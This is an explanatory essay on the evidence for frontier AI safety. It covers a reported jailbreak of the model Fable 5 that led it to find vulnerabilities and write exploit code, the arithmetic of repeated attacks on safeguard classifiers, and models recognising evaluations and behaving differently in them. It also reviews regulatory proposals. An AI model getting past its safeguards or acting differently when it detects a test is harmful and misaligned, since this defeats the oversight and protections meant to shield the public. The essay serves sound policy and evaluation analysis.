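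The same distinction applies to driving software. If Tesla advertised that its software made a car seven times safer, it would need evidence that the software alone caused the sevenfold difference. Its own figures show only about a twofold difference from manually driven Teslas. The film of a Tesla passing a school bus would refute an advertisement promising that the car always stops for school buses, but it would not refute either statistical comparison.

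## What one failure shows about a frontier AI model

Anthropic avoided Firestone's mistake of promising a product without faults. When it released its AI model Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it warned that probably no model can withstand every jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Three days later, a report of one jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone.

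### From release to withdrawal and back

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to a small group of organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. To make Fable 5 safe for the public, Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. It set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

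Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and hosts its models, tested Fable 5 that week. Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's best models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

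On June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Herrera and Nolan write that Anthropic could either fix the jailbreak or remove the models, while a source at Anthropic told Axios that officials simply demanded their removal. Soon after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

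The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick's terms, which AEI quotes, went well beyond that fix, with Anthropic agreeing to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity.

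### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the withdrawal, relied partly on test results. Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private groups had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, which works for a wide range of harmful tasks. Anthropic called the reported technique narrow.

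Results like these show that a universal jailbreak is hard to find, but they don't rule one out. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours against an earlier set of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that puts the success rate below one in 66,000 attempts, but only for attempts like theirs. A better method can quickly make such a record obsolete. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

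CNAS also reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic disclosed this when it released the model. The jailbreak is compatible with the claim about universal jailbreaks if AISI's technique covered few tasks, but anyone who read only the June 12 statement would have had a more favorable view of the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

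Anthropic's best argument was that Fable 5 had given Amazon nothing new. In its tests, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code for exploiting one of the vulnerabilities. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of anything in Amazon's report. The comparison would be less convincing if Anthropic's testers had directed the weaker models to the flawed code, since recognising a flaw is easier than finding it.

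The company also warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. A standard that allowed no jailbreaks would have that effect, because no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, has proved this.

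But the government may have meant a narrower standard. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the bar Mythos had set. A rule against any jailbreak of a Mythos-level model would have left GPT-5.5 on the market, but it would still have blocked each new model that reached that level, however trivial the jailbreak.

### The case for acting on one report

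A serious cyberattack could shut down a bank or a power grid, and the attacker would still have a working exploit after the model was withdrawn. Withdrawing Fable 5 is easy to reverse, because the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls or can cut off. An analysis in Lawfare contrasts this with open models and exported chips, which policymakers may be unable to recall. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. That is a more reasonable aim than waiting for a model that nobody can jailbreak.

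The earlier formula for weighing the two errors supports acting on weak evidence here. Suppose leaving a dangerous model online for three weeks would do 50 times as much harm as withdrawing a safe one for as long. The government should then act once the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 percent.

A minor jailbreak barely changes that probability, however, because testers find one in almost every model. Suppose officials thought there was a 10 percent chance that Fable 5 had a hole serious enough to expose the full abilities of Mythos 5. If testers would find a minor jailbreak in 95 percent of models with such a hole and in 90 percent of those without one, finding one raises the probability from 10 to only 10.5 percent. Officials with a 2 percent threshold should have objected before the release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government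 several times that Fable 5 was coming, and that the government did not object. Officials would have had a good reason to change their minds if there were evidence that the jailbreak had unlocked something unusually dangerous, but Anthropic denies that it did and the government has published no such evidence.

The government also had reason not to rely on Anthropic's judgment of its own product. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company first responded that this was "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Anthropic's June 12 statement mentioned only that the technique had identified minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its June 30 account also mentioned that Fable 5 had written exploit code. Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities Fable 5 should block,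 so this code is the best evidence that the safeguards failed at something they were meant to do, even if other models could also have written it.

Two days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory tests by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

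### Motive and missing evidence

Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that officials had either overreacted to something they did not fully understand or wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this decision arbitrary and its motive hard to determine.

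A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the same in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware. A third explanation, which Herrera and Nolan cite from the Washington Post, is that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that officials had lost trust in Anthropic over which foreign organisations could use Mythos. Like the suspension of Cruise's permits, the episode is therefore a poor test of whether one technical failure is enough to stop a product.

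Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had not published the directive, its reasons or its legal basis, although Bloomberg News later obtained a copy of the letter. Most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute. Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and concluded "It's not a jailbreak". But Anthropic had chosen her and given her the paper. Anthropic itself announced that government testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Amazon declined to discuss the details.

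Stamos compared the withdrawal unfavourably with the grounding of an aircraft, after which the manufacturer knows the reason and what it must do to fly again. He is right about the written rules, but the 737 MAX case shows that regulators sometimes have to ground an aircraft before anyone knows the cause. Investigators then publish their findings, so outsiders can judge whether the grounding was justified. The government could have done something similar here by releasing a summary of Amazon's results that left out the technique.

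### When attackers choose the input

Chance largely determines how often a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus, but an attacker who finds a request that an AI model's safeguards miss can send it as often as they like. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore the wrong measure of the danger.

Suppose a model has a billion conversations a month and gives dangerous help in ten of them. That is one failure in 100 million, which would look excellent in a company's safety report. But if all ten conversations belong to a criminal group that has found a prompt that always works, the safeguard fails every time against the people it was supposed to stop. The group could get dangerous help a thousand times the next month, and if it published the prompt, many more people could get it too.

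An attacker, like the Dawn Project, looks for the case most likely to fail. A tester who spends a week searching for the worst prompt is therefore imitating the use that matters, so the usual complaint that a staged test is unrepresentative is much weaker here.

Even a safeguard that works nearly every time can offer little protection against persistence. Suppose it stops 99 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

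1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent.

To keep that chance down to 5 percent, the safeguard would have to stop about 99.983 percent of attempts, failing only once in 5,850.

Actual failure rates can be in this range. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, puts the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once after about 210 attempts on the first model and about 50 on the second.

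Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a prompt that the safeguard reliably blocks achieves nothing, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than calculated. If the company closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, the chance of success from that account falls to about 18 percent. Someone with ten accounts has an 87 percent chance again, but has to pay for the accounts and risks detection with each one. This is why Anthropic combines its classifiers with monitoring and keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

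The attacker's cost is more informative than a percentage of blocked prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates this cost for four models. The safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The result supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards were unusually strong, though FAR.AI ran the test in July, after Anthropic had improved them.

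Anthropic's repair may also fail against a persistent attacker, because a classifier that blocks a technique in just over 99 percent of cases could still let it through after a few hundred independent attempts. Anthropic says that when the classifier doesn't block the technique, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If that is right, the repair is much better than the percentage implies.

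### No agreed mileage and no human driver

The failure rate a company measures depends on whether it counts conversations, attempted attacks or attackers, and on how many failures it detects. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to assess each conversation for misuse after responding. On Fable 5, this caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Since June it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. An earlier count of misuse would therefore have been too low, and a count that includes these cases still leaves out anything that every detector misses.

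False alarms also inflate the count. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a detector with these rates would flag about 130 harmless conversations for every harmful one it caught. Human reviewers could sort them, but the raw number of flags would be useless as a measure of harm.

A public AI model also has no obvious human benchmark. A robotaxi can be compared with the human driver it replaces, but Fable 5 does not replace a human who gave hacking help to anyone who asked. Anthropic instead compares it with other models. That comparison can show whether Fable 5 adds to the danger, but not whether the existing danger is acceptable.

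The worst harms have no useful record. Anthropic pointed out on June 12 that nobody had told it of a worrying jailbreak that led to harm, but the public had then used Fable 5 for only three days. By the rule of three, three days without an incident rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only an average above about one incident a day. An attack that takes weeks to prepare would not have happened yet. The many minor crashes in driving help researchers estimate the rate of serious ones, but nobody knows how many minor jailbreaks correspond to one attack on a power grid.

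### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate rare failures from limited tests. It starts with the probability, p, that each test query produces a particular bad response. Nearly all these probabilities are tiny, and the danger comes from the few largest. The paper converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the extremes. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Fitting that line to a small test and extending it gives a forecast of the highest p in a much larger set of queries.

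The method works on the same principle as estimating a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Jones and colleagues forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. In experiments on dangerous information, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is still a wide margin for a regulator, because a forecast of one dangerous response in ten million queries could mean a true rate of one in a million or one in 100 million.

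*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who repeat the same harmful request many times. It allows the chance of success to vary between requests. If every request has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 300 attempts will almost certainly succeed. If one request in 100 always works and the others never do, the average is also 1 percent, but repeating a request makes no difference.

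Real models lie between these extremes, so Feng and colleagues use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1, to describe how the chance of success per attempt varies across requests. For example, if that chance averages 1 percent and follows a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, the average chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is about 29 percent, compared with 95 percent in the simple calculation. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

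Both methods assume that future queries or attacks will resemble those in the test. They can estimate how much damage a known kind of attack will do at a larger scale, and it would be reasonable to require a company to publish such forecasts before a release. But the methods cannot predict when somebody will invent a new kind of attack, so a company also has to rely on continued testing and on reports from outsiders.

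### Models that recognise a test

A clean test record is also less reassuring if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. An AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones, using 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. This showed that the model could recognise many tests, but not that it behaved better in them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as a limitation of its safety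 assessment, the possibility that models are aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without misbehaving. The rule of three would normally put its failure rate below one in 1,000. But if the model recognised 90 percent of them as tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 300 are evidence of how it acts when it thinks the situation is real, and the upper bound rises to one in 100. A failure in a test can also mislead, if the model treated the scenario as fiction and would have acted more carefully in reality.

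This matters most for the risk that a model will do harm on its own initiative, and much less for Amazon's finding, because a person who wants the model's help will keep trying whether or not the model suspects it is being tested.

### A scale for single failures

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published with Fable 5's return, is an attempt to determine which single failures should count. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

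- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so the scores work roughly like logarithms, and adding them is like multiplying the underlying risks. A reviewer may raise the calculated level, for example if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives the examples of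 a public prompt that disables safeguards for many kinds of attack, which is CJS-4, and a database attack that common tutorials already teach, which is CJS-0.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. By Anthropic's account of Amazon's findings, the technique behind the withdrawal would get this rating, because weaker models could do the same. Within weeks of the dispute, then, Anthropic proposed a scale whose first criterion supports its own side. The criterion is still sensible, because a regulator should care whether stopping a model would make attacks harder. But the scale could not have settled the dispute, because officials who thought the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities would have given it a higher score.

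Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate how capability gain depends on what other tools can do. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is a serious flaw in Log4j, a free piece of software that a huge number of programs use. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same finding today scores zero, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

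The example works well for deciding whether to withdraw a model, but it also shows that the scale doesn't measure the total danger to the public. Soon after the flaw became public, scanners could find it, but a great many computers still hadn't been repaired. The capability gain would have fallen to almost nothing while the public was still in serious danger. A low score therefore means only that the model adds little to the danger, and officials would still have needed to get the computers repaired.

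Log4Shell also shows how hard it can be to establish the baseline. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw in 2021. In a real case, somebody would have to test that claim, and one failed attempt with a rival model would not prove it. Testing a fixed panel of widely available models, each with the same instructions and number of attempts, would be more reliable. It would also prevent a company from trying dozens of models until one matched the jailbroken result.

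The baseline can also rise over time. If each new model is allowed to be 10 percent more dangerous than those already available, ten releases in a row can raise the accepted danger to 2.6 times its original level. To detect this, the scale also needs a comparison with a fixed level of danger.

The draft also doesn't set out when a model should go offline. Anthropic promises to start work on preliminary safeguards as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. A government could require withdrawal after a CJS-4 jailbreak unless the company contains it within a set time, but that would need a separate rule.

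### Who should do the scoring

The developer can score a jailbreak fastest because it has the model, the logs and the engineers, but it loses money if the score is high. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and suggests giving it to an independent security organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article discloses that its author is a founding member of that project, though this does not affect the objection to self-scoring.

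Bringing in rival companies only partly solves the problem. Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all know the technology but have a commercial interest in the result. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed its own system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A common scale would let companies compare findings, but they would still be judging their own industry.

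CNAS wants the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. Its criteria resemble Anthropic's, but also include whether a technique works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task that the model carries out alone. This addition is useful because a model that can act for hours may do far more damage than one that answers a question.

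Government scoring would have answered the main factual question in June, whether other models could do the same thing. But the officials who wanted Fable 5 offline belonged to an administration already in conflict with Anthropic, so a secret government score would have convinced few critics. The scorer should be independent of both the company and the officials who decide on a withdrawal. It should have access to the model and its competitors, and publish the score with its reasons, leaving out only what would help an attacker.

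The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades, shows the risk of relying too heavily on such scores. Resilient Cyber cites research that choosing which flaws to repair by severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, because the score did not predict which ones attackers would use. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced the score as the basis for federal repair deadlines. A jailbreak's score could be misleading in the same way if it left out what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak is a much smaller problem in a shop's customer-service chatbot than in a model that can change the software running a power station.

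## Who should prove safety when frontier AI is licensed

A severity score can rank a jailbreak, but a law must specify what someone has to prove before a model is released, what happens after a failure is reported, what it takes to lift a suspension, and who decides. Congress had settled none of these questions when the government restricted Fable 5, and still had not by early December 2026.

### The rules already in force

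On June 2, ten days before that restriction, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. It called for a voluntary programme giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare, and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the programme became a licensing system anyway. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for the administration to approve a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished the programme's written terms in early August but declined to publish them.

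In practice, companies have the burden of proof, but nobody has published the standard they must meet. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that even the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would satisfy it. A company therefore can't tell whether it has proved enough, and an official can always ask for more. The White House has since made one definite demand. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

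State laws require less. Under California's SB 53, a developer must produce evidence about safety, but it does not have to persuade anyone that a model is safe before releasing it. The developer must publish a report before release that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

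An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the legislative analysis *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later laws. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have also enacted transparency and incident-reporting laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

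The EU's AI Act uses a rebuttable presumption. If a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model has the capabilities that create "systemic risk". The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission decides. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need permission to release it. If the presumption is wrong, the developer therefore does some extra testing and paperwork for a harmless model, which makes it easier to justify a trigger as crude as a count of operations.

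The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, including withdrawing a model from the market. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that companies still partly decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. A company that decides when to stop testing can stop before a failure appears.

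### The proposals in Congress

Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of them is law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), puts the burden more on the company as a whole than on each model. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to submit their safety practices to a licensed independent verifier.

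The verifier would check whether those practices ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The test resembles a positive risk balance and has the same weakness. If the verifier only compared expected values, a model with $100 billion of anticipated benefits could pass despite a 9 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, even if the victims received none of the benefits.

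The July text also puts a burden of proof on the verifier, which gives it a good reason to be strict. If models it has approved turn out to fail the test, the verifier loses its licence unless it can show that it identified the problem and that the developer failed to fix it.

The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not have counted as a "critical safety incident" under this text. The term covers unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, but not a user getting past a safeguard. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Commerce Secretary could still have suspended Fable 5, but only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, as the Foundation for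 American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s best* explains.

The July text would also have weakened Anthropic's main defence, that weaker models could do the same. It excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if a source other than a foundation model provides it. Foundation models are the broad class that includes Fable 5 and its rivals. This condition would help stop the accepted level of danger from rising with every release. But for help with weapons and cyberattacks, the text covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", so a company could still argue that a rival's public model makes it available.

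Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, goes further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they would bear the burden of proof each time. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use, and would require models to meet government standards. The Republican, Celeste Maloy, said developers should be able to "show they've done their homework" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most other measures would take 18 months.

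Two other proposals would let the government stop a model. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*).

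### Anthropic's draft and the judge

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that puts the burden of proof on the government. Politico published it in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill's harm thresholds are much the same as the FRONTIER Act's. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the risk would also have to be imminent.

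The judge would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes a critic who notes that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission favours the developer, although no judge would ignore that harm completely, since the government's whole case would be about a catastrophe. Under the earlier formula for weighing the two errors, a judge who counted only the harm of a wrongful ban would have to be certain before banning the model.

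The government would have to prove only that a model poses a risk, not that it will cause a disaster. Under the ordinary civil standard, a judge who was 60 percent sure that a model posed an imminent 2 percent risk of catastrophe could rule for the government, if 2 percent was serious enough. Getting the evidence would be harder, because the department would have to make its own detailed case about a model whose logs and internal tests belong to the company. The draft requires outside evaluators, but they could certify themselves, and one lawyer quoted by Hashim expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

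Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved after officials gave it 90 minutes to act in June. But Congress could let a judge decide and still require the company to prove that its model is safe. Anthropic has said it will revise its draft bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

| System | Status in early December 2026 | Before release | After a serious failure | Who can stop the model |
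|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review programme | In use, terms unpublished | Developer must satisfy officials | Officials may restrict the model | The administration |
| California's SB 53 | Enacted | Developer publishes its risk assessment | Developer reports to the state | No approval or suspension system |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August | Developer assesses and reduces systemic risk | Developer reports; the Commission may investigate | The European Commission |
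| FRONTIER Act | Bill, since revised | Outside verifier reviews the largest developers | Developer reports; emergency order possible | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Announced December 3 | Developer must win approval | Government may block a dangerous model | The new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Model must meet government standards | Emergency order possible | The Commerce Secretary |
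| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Outside evaluator assesses the developer and its models | Commerce takes its case to court | A federal judge |

Once a model is offline, the burden of proof usually shifts to the developer. Officials let Fable 5 return after Anthropic repaired the reported fault and accepted further conditions. The European Commission can close a case by making a company's promised safeguards binding. Even under Anthropic's draft, the company would probably have to prove that its repair worked, because American courts ordinarily require anyone who wants a standing order lifted to show that circumstances have changed.

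### The case for putting the burden on developers

A developer can test its model without safeguards, read the logs of internal use and compare the results with those of earlier models. A critic can usually do little more than send prompts to the released version. The developer should therefore produce the evidence, according to Hay and Spier's reasoning about costs. It is less clear whether the developer should also lose when the evidence is evenly balanced, especially if government evaluators inside the companies had as much access as the SAFE AI Act would give them.

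The developer also keeps the profit from a release, while many of the people at risk may never use the model. Making companies pay for the damage only partly corrects this. A company with $100 billion in assets can pay at most a tenth of the cost of a trillion-dollar disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.

In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups ask that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. This also affects the burden of proof, because a company that writes its own standard chooses what it has to prove.

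*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, uses drug regulation as one of its models. The argument from irreversible harm has a long history there. In 1937, an American drug company's laboratory cleared a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

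That law still let a company start selling if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within 60 days. In 1962, Congress gave the agency 180 days and required its approval before sale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in one proposal for AI. Developers would have to submit their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, but could release them if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI had 30 days but needed 40, developers could release every model, however dangerous.

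### What a reviewer could reject

Under approval regulation, a company cannot legally sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. *Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's procedure for certifying aircraft designs to any model whose training would use more than a set amount of computation:

1. Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model, forecasts how its capabilities will develop, and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
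2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the requirements.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions under which the developer may release it and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

The regulator can refuse to let training start, reject a planned experiment as too weak, or find that the results do not meet a requirement. If the regulator and developer agree on the experiments first, the developer cannot choose its tests after seeing which ones the model passes.

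The list of requirements is the weak point. Engineers know what loads a wing must withstand, but nobody has a comparable list for a model that can write software, give medical advice and run a company's accounts. *Certified Safe* counts the missing requirements and the lack of reliable experiments among its five main challenges. It also praises the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. But that figure leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad and showed that a regulator can certify a design that rests on a false assumption.

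A safety case lets the developer choose its own argument instead of following a fixed list. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument that the system meets that objective, the evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

In their sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million. The developer argues that its model is not capable enough to cause such an event. Experts identify the abilities that would make one possible, and tests show that the model lacks them. The scope specifies who can use the model and leaves a margin for improvements, such as a year's progress in prompting. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer needs a new safety case.

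A reviewer could reject any part of this argument. The objective might allow too much risk, the experts might have missed a dangerous ability, or the testers might have given up too early. The company might also plan to let customers retrain the model, which the argument did not cover.

There is particular reason to doubt the probability in the objective. By the rule of three, a company would need 30 million years without such an event to establish it from experience, so the company has to rely almost entirely on argument. Suppose the argument has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and that the yearly risk of disaster is one in 1,000 if it is. The overall risk is then at least one in 100,000, a hundred times the limit. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics think they can create false confidence, although most practitioners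 consider them effective.

### Can a developer meet the burden now?

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, came close to testing this in October 2026. It reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

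Anthropic would therefore meet its burden of proof if it had to show that the risk was more likely low than not, because METR's best guess would support that. The same evidence would not be enough if Anthropic had to rule out a serious risk with confidence.

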